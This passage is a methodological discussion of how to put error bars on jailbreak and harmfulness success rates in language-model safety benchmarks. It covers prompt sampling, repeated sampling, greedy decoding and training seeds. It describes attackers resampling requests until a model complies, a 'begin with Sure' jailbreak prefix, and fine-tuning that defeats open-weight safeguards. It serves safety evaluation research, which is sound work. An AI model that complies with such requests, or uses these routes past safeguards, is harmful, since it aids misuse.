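A more basic objection to all these intervals is that a researcher who runs SORRY-Bench tests all 440 of its prompts. If a model at temperature zero answers 66 of them, its ASR on SORRY-Bench is 15%, and there is nothing left to estimate unless the judge has made mistakes. Kotawala accepts this point for comparisons too: the gap between two models on a fixed list of prompts is a fixed quantity and needs no significance test.

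*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test questions but not over the wider population.

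Treating the prompts as a fixed list is right for some purposes. A bank may have 300 requests that its chatbot must never answer. If the new checkpoint answers nine of them, the bank doesn't need a confidence interval to know it has a problem. This approach is also appropriate when a laboratory is checking whether it can reproduce another laboratory's result on the same prompts.

A result that applies only to the prompts in the test set can't support a claim that fine-tuning eroded a model's safety, because that claim also covers requests outside the test set. Supporting it requires treating the prompts as a sample of a wider set of requests, which makes the error bars larger.

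Benchmark prompts are not a random sample of harmful requests, which makes it hard to generalize from them to harmful requests as a whole. Xie and colleagues found that ten earlier test sets, taken together, contained over three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. Every AdvBench prompt is a command, although real users also ask questions. Such choices can change the ASR more than sampling error does. When Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 requests in technical terms, the ASR rose by 8 to 19 points on all eight models they tested. With 440 prompts and an ASR of 30%, the ordinary interval is only ±4.3 points. Adding a thousand more prompts in the original style would narrow that interval, but it still wouldn't account for the effect of wording.

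Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so the two sets don't represent ordinary traffic, though their makers never intended them to. The prompts might still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

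So the interval applies only to prompts that the same people might have written in the same way, which is a narrower pool than researchers would like. It is still useful, because a rise in harmfulness that could disappear with another set of prompts from the same people is weak evidence about harmful requests in general. A rise that would probably persist across such sets may still not carry over to real users.

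Categories can also be treated as fixed, with only the prompts inside them treated as a sample. The table above treats SORRY-Bench's 44 categories as a sample from a larger range of topics, but Xie and colleagues built their list by merging the categories of ten earlier sets and refining it until four authors agreed that nothing was missing. If the claim concerns only these 44 topics, equally weighted, the choice of topics adds no error. Only the variation within categories remains, so the variance is roughly 1 − *ρ* times the ordinary variance. At an ASR of 30% and a *ρ* of 0.3, the half-width is then 3.6 points, compared with 8.2 when the categories are treated as a sample. Researchers should state which claim they are making, because the same data justify either interval. Families of near-duplicates should still be treated as a sample, because a new set of prompts written in the same way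 would contain different families.

### Testing on part of a benchmark

Many studies use only some of a benchmark's prompts. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, chosen to save computing time, focus on harder requests or remove poor prompts. Many papers describe the selection badly or not at all, so readers can't repeat it or check whether the test prompts overlap with the training data.

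Testing on a random subset of a benchmark widens the error bar. Choosing the subset in a non-random way can also shift the measured rate, and the interval doesn't account for that shift. For example, a researcher might keep only the prompts that the starting model refused. The starting model then has an attack success rate of zero by construction, so fine-tuning can only raise the measured rate or leave it unchanged.

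Beyer and colleagues also defend small sets. Jailbreak research takes a lot of computation, and one standard attack, GCG, runs the model 256,000 times per prompt at its default settings. Small sets let university groups test ideas quickly, and they are enough when the effect is large. One study they cite used 50 prompts to show that attacks tailored to a model can succeed nearly every time. Fifty prompts are enough to support that claim, since 50 successes in 50 attempts give a Wilson interval of 93% to 100%. They also note that 100 carefully selected questions can closely reproduce a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test with over 15,000 questions. A small harmfulness set would need equally careful selection, and even then it would reproduce only the score on the full benchmark, not the rate over a wider population of prompts.

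Saving compute is a much weaker reason to use a small benchmark in most fine-tuning studies. A test with plain requests needs one response per prompt, and Xie and colleagues' judge labels all 440 SORRY-Bench responses in about 11 seconds on a single GPU. Large effects can justify a small benchmark when models are trained on openly harmful data, but not when studies measure the smaller rises in harmfulness that often follow benign fine-tuning.

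Beyer and colleagues propose that future benchmarks include a small official subset for quick experiments, with the full set still required for a paper's main claims. They acknowledge that reviewers may come to accept results from the subset alone.

### Results for single categories

Rates for individual categories also come from small subsets of the prompts, so they are imprecise even when well above zero. If a model answers 3 of the 10 prompts in a SORRY-Bench category, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%. If it answers 9 of the 30 prompts in a HEx-PHI category, the interval runs from 17% to 48%.

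Xie and colleagues report that in 41 of the 44 categories, at least one of their 56 models refused every request. Some of these results probably reflect real policies, such as Gemini's on legal advice. But a model that answers 20% of such requests has an 11% chance of refusing all ten prompts in a category, so about six of 56 such models would do so by luck. Averaging over models reduces this noise, but the average for harassment still depends on the same ten prompts.

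The same caution applies to a claim that fine-tuning increased harmfulness most in one particular category. With 44 categories, the largest rise will often be partly due to chance, so testing it requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

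## How much the rate changes when the same model answers again

A checkpoint's attack success rate (ASR) can change from run to run, even on a fixed set of prompts. When each prompt gets one response, the binomial error bar includes this variation. Collecting more responses per prompt shortens the error bar, but only down to a limit that depends on the number of prompts.

### Why the same prompt gets different responses

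Above temperature zero, one random token can turn a refusal into an answer. Suppose a model starts about 80% of its responses to a prompt with "Sorry" and 20% with "Here". Many of the responses that start with "Here" will go on to help, because each later token depends on the earlier ones.

At temperature zero, a model can still give different responses to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the shape of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a prompt can therefore get slightly different token probabilities alone and in a batch. This changes the response if the two most probable tokens are nearly tied.

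Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes variation between runs mainly to server load, which varies unpredictably and changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many people blame the parallel hardware itself, but the paper points out that a GPU gives bit-for-bit identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data.

Hardware and batch size can change a model's score substantially, even with greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across these combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. Refusals are much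 shorter than maths solutions, so they probably offer fewer chances for two tokens to be so nearly tied that rounding changes which one is chosen.

Some software now has a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode makes a result repeatable, but the result still shows only one of the responses the model might give.

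### Prompt variance and response variance

Let *pᵢ* be the *compliance probability* of prompt *i*, the probability that the model's response to it gets a harmful label. Suppose a researcher collects *K* responses to each of *n* prompts and averages the *K* labels for each prompt. For a given prompt, this average has mean *pᵢ* and variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*K*. The prompts also differ from one another in *pᵢ*, which contributes a variance of Var(*pᵢ*). By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up. The ASR averages over *n* independent prompts, which divides the sum by *n*:

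variance of the ASR = Var(*pᵢ*)/*n* + mean[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)]/(*nK*).

The part before the plus sign is the *prompt variance*, and the part after it is the *response variance*. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise.

With one response per prompt, the formula reduces to the binomial one. If *p* is the average of the *pᵢ*, then Var(*pᵢ*) = mean[*pᵢ*²] − *p*² and mean[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] = *p* − mean[*pᵢ*²]. Their sum is *p*(1 − *p*), so the binomial error bar already includes the randomness of single responses.

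### What extra responses buy

*K* divides only the response variance. However many responses the researcher collects, the variance of the ASR can't fall below Var(*pᵢ*)/*n*.

For example, a model that always refuses 70% of prompts, always answers 10%, and answers each of the remaining 20% a quarter of the time would have an ASR of 15%. Var(*pᵢ*) is 0.09 and mean[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] is 0.0375, so with one response per prompt, 71% of the variance comes from differences between prompts. The table gives 95% half-widths in percentage points for a test with 440 prompts.

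| Responses per prompt | Prompts as a sample | Prompts as a fixed list | Same number of responses, each to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.3 | ±1.8 | ±3.3 |
| 5 | ±2.9 | ±0.8 | ±1.5 |
| 20 | ±2.8 | ±0.4 | ±0.7 |

Sampling twenty responses per prompt instead of one takes twenty times the computation and shortens the interval by about 15%. Using the same computation on new prompts would shorten it by 78%. Resampling works well only when the claim is about these exact 440 prompts, as it would be if they were a bank's list of forbidden requests, because variance between prompts then doesn't add to the uncertainty. But new prompts take more work to write than extra responses take to generate, so resampling may be a researcher's only practical option.

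The right-hand column also shows the error from putting all 2,200 responses from five runs into the binomial formula. The formula gives ±1.5 instead of the correct ±2.9 because five responses to one prompt are not independent draws from the pool of requests. Miller recommends averaging the labels for each prompt, then calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages.

Extra responses per prompt reduce the variance more when a model's answers to the same prompt vary more. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the response variance twice the prompt variance at *K* = 1. Two responses per prompt then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

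To find out which case applies, a researcher needs at least two responses per prompt and a correction for the randomness that remains in each prompt's average. This randomness makes the variance of the averages overstate Var(*pᵢ*), so Wang subtracts the mean of *ȳᵢ*(1 − *ȳᵢ*)/(*K* − 1), where *ȳᵢ* is the average label for prompt *i*. The correction matters most when comparing two models. In a test with five answers to each maths problem, omitting it produced errors of about 70% in the estimated variance across questions of the difference between models, even with 2,000 problems.

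A more obvious way to estimate response variance is to run the whole test several times and use the spread of the ASRs, as Fraser and colleagues did with five runs. This method doesn't capture prompt variance, and it ignores the information in the results for individual questions. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate from the individual questions.

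### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters change their answers to harmful requests. The test used 876 prompts, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

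Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 responses. The table shows this percentage for the five responses at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

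Some labels changed between runs even at temperature zero, partly because of rounding in the model's calculations and partly because the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text. All five temperature-zero responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. Most of the differences in wording didn't change the label.

Using three labels instead of two also adds flips. The average flip rate over 20 responses was 24.9%, but it fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. An ASR uses only two labels, so the lower figures are more relevant to it.

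The unstable prompts, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, were concentrated in a few topics. Of the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The mix of topics in a test set therefore affects its response variance, and leaving out HarmBench's copyright prompts, as some researchers do, probably reduces it.

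Larsen then asked how many responses it takes to establish how a model usually behaves on a prompt. For Llama, with a larger Llama model as the judge, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses across temperatures 92.5% of the time. A single response matched the majority of the five at its own temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. To get agreement above 97%, he recommends one response at temperature zero, three at 0.3, five at 0.7 or 1.0, and ten when pooling temperatures.

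The study recommends using five responses, but it can't show that five are enough because it compares the majority result from those five with itself, so the two always agree.

Researchers can estimate an ASR without finding each prompt's majority label. If a model answers a prompt 30% of the time, that prompt should contribute 0.3 to the rate, which is what a single random response contributes on average. A majority vote over many responses would count the prompt as a refusal. Taking more responses can therefore make the ASR less accurate if researchers keep only the majority label, but not if they average the labels.

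Larsen's figures also put a bound on how much resampling could shorten the interval for a single ASR. At temperature 1.0, an average of 92.6% of Llama's five responses to a prompt had the most common label for that prompt. If every non-refusal counts as a success, the response variance, mean[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)], was at most about 0.074. Llama refused 79.3% of the time over all temperatures, which implies a total variance per prompt of about 0.164. Response variance was therefore less than half of the total, and even unlimited resampling would have shortened the interval by no more than about a quarter.

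### Why flips partly cancel in the average

Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a serious problem for claims about single prompts but a smaller one for the ASR, because changes from refusal to compliance partly cancel changes in the other direction.

Suppose the response to each of 24% of 440 prompts is a coin toss between harmful and harmless, and the model always treats the others the same way. Across runs, the number of harmful responses then has a standard deviation of about 5, which is only 1.2 percentage points of ASR. Most prompts that flip have probabilities further from 50%, so they add even less variation.

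When the same model repeats a small test, its score changes by a few points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked 40 model configurations the same 180 questions about self-interest twice. Each configuration's two scores typically differed by about 3 points, but some scores rose and others fell, so the average change was only 0.6 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and found that repeating a test changed the gap between the two refusal rates by 1 to 6 points.

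Response randomness matters more when a researcher compares two models on the same prompts. Requests that both models reliably refuse add little to the variance of the difference, so much of the prompt variance disappears. In Kaplan's comparisons between fine-tuned versions of a model, response randomness made up 73% to 96% of the variability. Wang also found that response noise usually exceeds question noise in such comparisons, though only on tests of correct answers, such as maths and coding. Collecting a few responses per prompt may therefore be more worthwhile in a before-and-after study than the table above suggests.

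Flips between harmful and harmless answers cancel out only if they are independent from prompt to prompt. Changing the temperature affects every prompt at once, so it can shift the overall rate.

### For and against greedy decoding

Greedy decoding needs only one response per prompt and is nearly repeatable, and most published results in this field use it. It is also the right setting for testing a chatbot that will run at temperature zero.

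Greedy decoding is much less useful for reducing error. In Miller's example of probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it turns every probability below one half into 0 and the rest into 1. This removes the response variance but triples the prompt variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance for one sampled response. The error bar is therefore just as long, and extra responses can no longer shorten it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Question noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and response noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

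Greedy decoding can also change the rate itself. For a fifth of the prompts, the model in the worked example answers 25% of the time. If greedy decoding made it refuse those prompts every time, its ASR would fall from 15% to 10%, but users who sample its responses would still see 15%. This is a simplification, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, not the most probable label for the whole response. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts, with an added instruction to begin the response with "Sure". The model looked safer in a single greedy run than in repeated sampling at temperature 1.0, and its greedy refusal rate was above the 95% interval for the sampled average. That interval treats the prompts as fixed, so the choice of prompts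 doesn't explain the gap.

The bias can also make a model look less safe. In Larsen's data, the share of fully compliant responses was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0. He suggests that responses at that temperature may have been less coherent, not that the models were safer. Since nobody can reliably predict the direction of the bias, a result from greedy decoding is poor evidence of how a chatbot that uses sampling will behave.

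Wang calls low temperatures and fixed seeds brittle ways to remove noise because they work only for exactly the same model, and fine-tuning changes the weights. If a model is almost equally likely to refuse or answer a request, a tiny change in its weights can turn a greedy refusal into a greedy answer. For example, if the probability of compliance rises from 49% to 51%, the prompt's contribution to the total rises by 0.02 when averaged over sampled responses, but it can rise by 1 under greedy decoding.

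For a chatbot that samples its responses, a better default is to test at the temperature it will use in deployment, with a few responses per prompt. Miller gives similar advice, and for multiple-choice tests suggests a shortcut of reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. That shortcut doesn't work for harmful requests, because the judge has to read a whole response.

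### The average rate and the at-least-once rate

Some researchers count a prompt as a success if any of its *K* responses is harmful. The expected rate is then

mean[1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴷ].

This *at-least-once rate* rises with *K*, while the expected average rate doesn't change. In the worked example, the average stays at 15%, but the at-least-once rate is 15% with one response, 25% with five and 30% with twenty. As *K* grows, it approaches the share of prompts that the model ever answers. Comparing this rate before and after fine-tuning therefore requires the same *K* for both models. The rate also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes, because one refusal wrongly labelled as harmful makes the whole prompt count as a success.

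The average success rate when each user asks once can be far below the rate at which a persistent attacker succeeds at least once. Nguyen and colleagues sent unmodified requests for 50 harmful goals, 100 times each. Single responses rarely succeeded, but a manual check found at least one success for about 42% of the goals. The Wilson interval for that figure runs from 29% to 56%, because repeating the requests did not increase the number of goals.

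Larsen found at least one fully compliant response for 454 of his 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For half of those, the expected number of attempts before the first success was two or fewer. Some of these combinations involve requests that the model nearly always answers, so the figure doesn't mean that two attempts will get past a typical refusal.

An attacker who can choose the request cares most about the prompt the model is most likely to comply with. Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one JailbreakBench prompt less than 2% of the time. Such a prompt can exist even when the average compliance rate is low, and one response isn't enough to tell it apart from a prompt that the model answers only occasionally.

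## How much the rate changes when the training is run again

The error bars so far describe a single checkpoint. If a researcher repeats a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings but a new seed, the second checkpoint will usually have a somewhat different true attack success rate (ASR). A claim about a training recipe therefore needs an error bar that also covers this variation.

### What a training seed changes

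Training goes through the data in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. The seed fixes the order of the examples. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a different order produces a different model. Many fine-tuning runs use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the seed also sets the starting values of some added weights, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) explain in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

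The order of the training data can affect the rate a good deal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in all six possible orders, and much of the variation in the final ASR depended on which task came last. Shuffling individual examples is a much smaller change, but it still affects the rate.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rate changes between training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They ran its preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, with three seeds that changed only the order of the pairs, then repeated the run with the first seed. They sampled 20 responses per prompt to keep sampling noise small. The table shows the percentage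 of responses that the judge did not label as refusals.

| Test set | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Seed A repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 28.4 | 32.6 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| HarmBench | 35.4 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 35.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 8.8 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 9.1 |

Repeating the training with seed A gave slightly different rates because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Across all seven prompt sources, the repeat changed the rate by at most 1.6 percentage points, while the rates for the three seeds differed by 2.8 to 7.6 points. Fixing the seed therefore makes a result nearly repeatable, but the result may not be typical of the training recipe. Testing with more prompts doesn't solve this, because seed B's checkpoint would still comply with SORRY-Bench requests about four points more often than seed A's.

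Kirouane and Petrocheilos found large differences between repeated training runs, though they measured accuracy and not safety. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw almost no gain on a 1,000-question test, and spent several weeks building five more sets of training data. Then they retrained one configuration with new seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they were trying to interpret. The usual error bar for the choice of questions was only ±3.4 points.

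### An interval over training runs

Suppose a researcher runs a recipe *R* times with different seeds and tests every checkpoint on the same prompts. Let *m* be the mean of the *R* measured rates and *s* their standard deviation, calculated with *R* − 1 in the denominator. The 95% interval for the recipe's average rate on those prompts is

*m* ± *t* · *s*/√*R*,

where *t* comes from the t distribution with *R* − 1 degrees of freedom. It replaces the usual 1.96 because a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of *s*.

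| Runs | *t* | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 *s* |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 *s* |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 *s* |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 *s* |

The three SORRY-Bench rates above have a mean of 30.3% and deviations of −1.9, 2.3 and −0.4 points. The squared deviations add up to 9.06. Dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives *s* = 2.1 points, so the half-width is 2.48 × 2.1, or 5.3 points. The interval runs from 25.0% to 35.6%, which is wide for three checkpoints whose rates are within about four points of each other.

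If five runs had produced the same mean and the same *s*, the half-width would be 1.24 × 2.1, or 2.6 points, and the interval would run from 27.7% to 32.9%. The two extra runs would halve the interval's width. Most of this reduction comes from the drop in *t*, and later runs narrow the interval much less.

A 95% interval calculated as *m* ± 1.96 *s*/√*R*, where *m* and *s* are the mean and sample standard deviation of the rates from *R* runs, is too narrow when *R* is small. If the rates follow a normal distribution, it contains the true average only 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five.

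Papers often report a mean "± standard deviation" over seeds. With three runs, the 95% interval for the mean is about two and a half times as wide as that range. Other papers draw a band from the lowest run to the highest. With five runs, this band misses the recipe's median rate only if all five runs fall on the same side of the median, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The band is therefore a 94% interval for the median. With three runs, it is only a 75% interval.

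The spread between runs already includes the randomness of sampled responses, because that randomness affects each run's measured rate. The spread doesn't include error from the choice of prompts, which all the runs share, or from a judge's tendency to overcount or undercount harmful responses.

The t interval also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed across runs, which three runs are too few to check. Two of the Greek scores almost agree and the third is far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter. The interval doesn't account for a kind of failure that none of the runs showed. The formula gives 73.8 ± 10.9 for all three runs, but it would have given 76.3 ± 1.3 if Kirouane and Petrocheilos had happened to run only the two good seeds, even though *t* is enormous for two runs.

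### Five seeds on two models

Fraser and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how much the rate varies between runs of benign fine-tuning. They trained two open models on each of two instruction datasets with five seeds, saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 100 checkpoints. They got another 50 by training Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and tested all 150 on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts.

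Fraser and colleagues first measured how much the result varies without retraining. They ran the prompts five times on each starting model and on one fine-tuned version of it, at temperature 0.7. The five results usually varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting models. This makes sense if fine-tuning turns some firm refusals into borderline cases, since a prompt that a model always refuses adds nothing to the variation. They concluded that luck in a single measurement could change how a researcher interprets the result.

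Next they compared the five training seeds. The checkpoints still differed at temperature zero, and they attribute all of that remaining variation to the training seed. At temperature 0.7, randomness in the responses adds to the randomness from training. The difference was largest for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where one seed gave an attack success rate of 73% and another gave 82%.

Response sampling alone would typically produce a gap smaller than those nine points. At an ASR of about 77.5%, the total variance per prompt is 0.775 × 0.225, or 0.174. Larsen's data for a larger Llama model suggest that response sampling accounts for at most about half of this variance. If it accounts for half, each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.087/440), or 1.4 points. The highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution are typically 2.3 standard deviations apart, so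 five tests of a single checkpoint would span about 3.3 points. In the worst case, where every prompt has the same 77.5% chance of an answer, the span would be about 4.6 points.

A nine-point span implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Response sampling has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so it accounts for roughly an eighth of the variance (1.4² / 3.9²), and about a quarter in the worst case. This calculation tends to understate the share from response sampling, because nine points is the widest of 20 spans (two models, two datasets and five passes). The widest of 20 would typically cover about four standard deviations, which lowers the estimated standard deviation to 2.2 points and raises the share from response sampling to about 40%. The training seed therefore probably explains more than half of the variance, though this estimate is rough.

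The size of the rise in ASR varied with the seed, but for both open models and both datasets the ASR rose substantially above the starting model's. This is good evidence that benign fine-tuning made these models less safe, but the 82% ASR for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly is the result of one run.

Smaller effects are harder to distinguish from the variation between seeds. For the fine-tuned Llama models, the average ASR was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over seeds overlapped a lot. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher with only one checkpoint might have reached the opposite conclusion.

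There were two exceptions to the large rises. When Llama trained on its own answers, the ASR rose much less, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was lower than before. This suggests that the new content of the training data does most of the damage, and not the mechanics of fine-tuning. The second exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which the team could fine-tune only through the company's service. Its average ASR fell below that of the starting model in five runs on Alpaca, although the runs varied widely. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. (The company also flagged their account over the prompts about political campaigning, so these five runs used 430 prompts.)

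*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a follow-up from the same group, limits how far the main result extends. It covers four models, five datasets and four LoRA settings. Harmfulness usually rose in the first two passes through the data and then fell. Among the models trained on tasks with checkable answers, only the 1B Llama ended with higher average harmfulness than it started with. The study's error bands show variation between settings, not between seeds.

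Repeating training runs costs money, so researchers have to choose between testing more models and repeating the training of one model, and the better choice depends on the claim they want to make. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider that five runs of one model may be worth more than single runs of five models.

Fine-tuning five models once each can support a general claim that a dataset erodes the safety of small open models, because the spread among the five increases in harmfulness rate already includes random variation between runs. It can't show that Llama's safety eroded more than Mistral's, since the difference between two single runs may come from their random seeds.

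### When the worst run matters most

An average over seeds is the right summary for customers who fine-tune a model once, in good faith. A safeguard against deliberate misuse has to meet a stricter standard, because an attacker can train several times and keep the most harmful model.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined how repeating the training affects results for two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, which aim to keep a downloadable model safe even after someone fine-tunes it for harmful purposes. The published tests of RepNoise kept the training data in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so they contained no randomness. Qi, Wei and colleagues used the same code, data and model but shuffled the training data and ran each test five times with different seeds.

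The published results were reproducible, since they fell within the range of the five new ones. But in two of the RepNoise tests, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no safeguard. TAR is supposed to remove dangerous biological knowledge, which its developers measured with multiple-choice questions. In two of the three published tests, accuracy was at the 25% expected from guessing, and in the third it was about 45%. In the reruns, accuracy with the worst of five seeds exceeded 60% in all three tests, close to the original model's accuracy.

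A single run is very weak evidence that failures are rare. If a safeguard fails in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The formula behind the rule of three applies with runs in place of prompts. After *R* runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*R*). This limit is 95% for one run and 45% for five. Showing that fewer than one run in ten fails would take 29 runs without a failure.

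Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning about seeds in *A Few Steps Further*. In all 72 of their runs on defended models, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release.

### Why the same prompts can fail at different rates

A fine-tuning run starts from a model that already depends on earlier random choices. In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues separated the stages of training. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then did two separate safety-training runs from each of the 75 base models. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

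They then divided the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates between the three stages:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run on the same data | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Seed of the safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide, so the ranking of the three is uncertain, but about half of the variance clearly comes from random differences between runs on the same data. An estimate of the average rate for a pretraining dataset based on a single model has a standard error of 3.44 points. When Chang and colleagues ranked two datasets by comparing one model from each, the order was the reverse of the one based on the full set of models 23.4% of the time.

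The standard error also depends on which stage a researcher repeats. Using three base models with one round of safety training each reduces it to 1.99 points. Using one base model with three rounds of safety training would reduce it only to about 3.0 points, if the shares in the table apply on the same scale, because this doesn't reduce the error from pretraining. Pretraining adds error to a claim about language models in general, but not to a claim about a specific released model, such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose pretraining run is fixed.

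Chang and colleagues calculated each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. The correlation averaged 0.984 for models that shared a base model but had different safety-training seeds, 0.811 for two pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models with different pretraining data.

A new safety-training seed changes the overall rate but barely changes which prompts are vulnerable. Both can be true because the correlation between two models' per-prompt rates is unaffected by a shift that is equal across all prompts. Suppose one model answers three prompts 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and another answers them 15%, 45% and 75% of the time. The correlation is exactly 1, but the ASRs differ by 5 points. Plausibly, the base model largely determines which requests are hardest to refuse, while the seed slightly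 changes how often the model refuses overall.

Fixed cut-offs hide some of this stability. Of the prompts that succeeded at least 90% of the time against one model, only 75% did so against its twin from the same base. A slight shift in the overall rate, or a little sampling noise, can move a prompt from 90% to 85%, below the cut-off, so a list of "prompts that break the model" can change more than the model's behaviour does.

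The high correlation also answers the objection that more prompts would help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that differences between training runs on a fixed test set overstate, on average, the differences in their true error. Two equally good networks can fail on different questions, and a larger test would average out the resulting difference in scores. For networks trained to convergence, the variance in true error was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set.

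That ratio probably doesn't hold for refusals in models that share a base. If it did, most of the variation between seeds would vanish on a large enough test. With a correlation of 0.984 and similar variation across prompts in both models, disagreement on individual prompts would typically separate two ASRs by less than half a percentage point on a 440-prompt test. The observed differences of several points must therefore be mostly general shifts, which adding prompts would not remove.

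### Starting models that look alike

Two models that start with the same measured ASR can become less safe by different amounts after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining one partly trained, billion-parameter model on six different kinds of text, producing six versions. After identical instruction tuning, the versions refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. All six then received the same further training, which was unrelated to safety.

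One experiment further trained versions of a language model on arithmetic. In the version last trained before that on ordinary web text, the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8 over three seeds. In the version last trained on text about safety, it fell by 6.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The 95% intervals, calculated separately for each version, are 9.9 to 23.9 and −2.1 to 14.3, which overlap.

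But both versions used the same three seeds, so Lu and colleagues could subtract the losses seed by seed. The difference averaged 10.8 points with a standard deviation of only 1.0, which gives an interval of 8.3 to 13.3. Pairing removes the random variation that two runs with the same seed share, and here they seem to have shared a lot of it.

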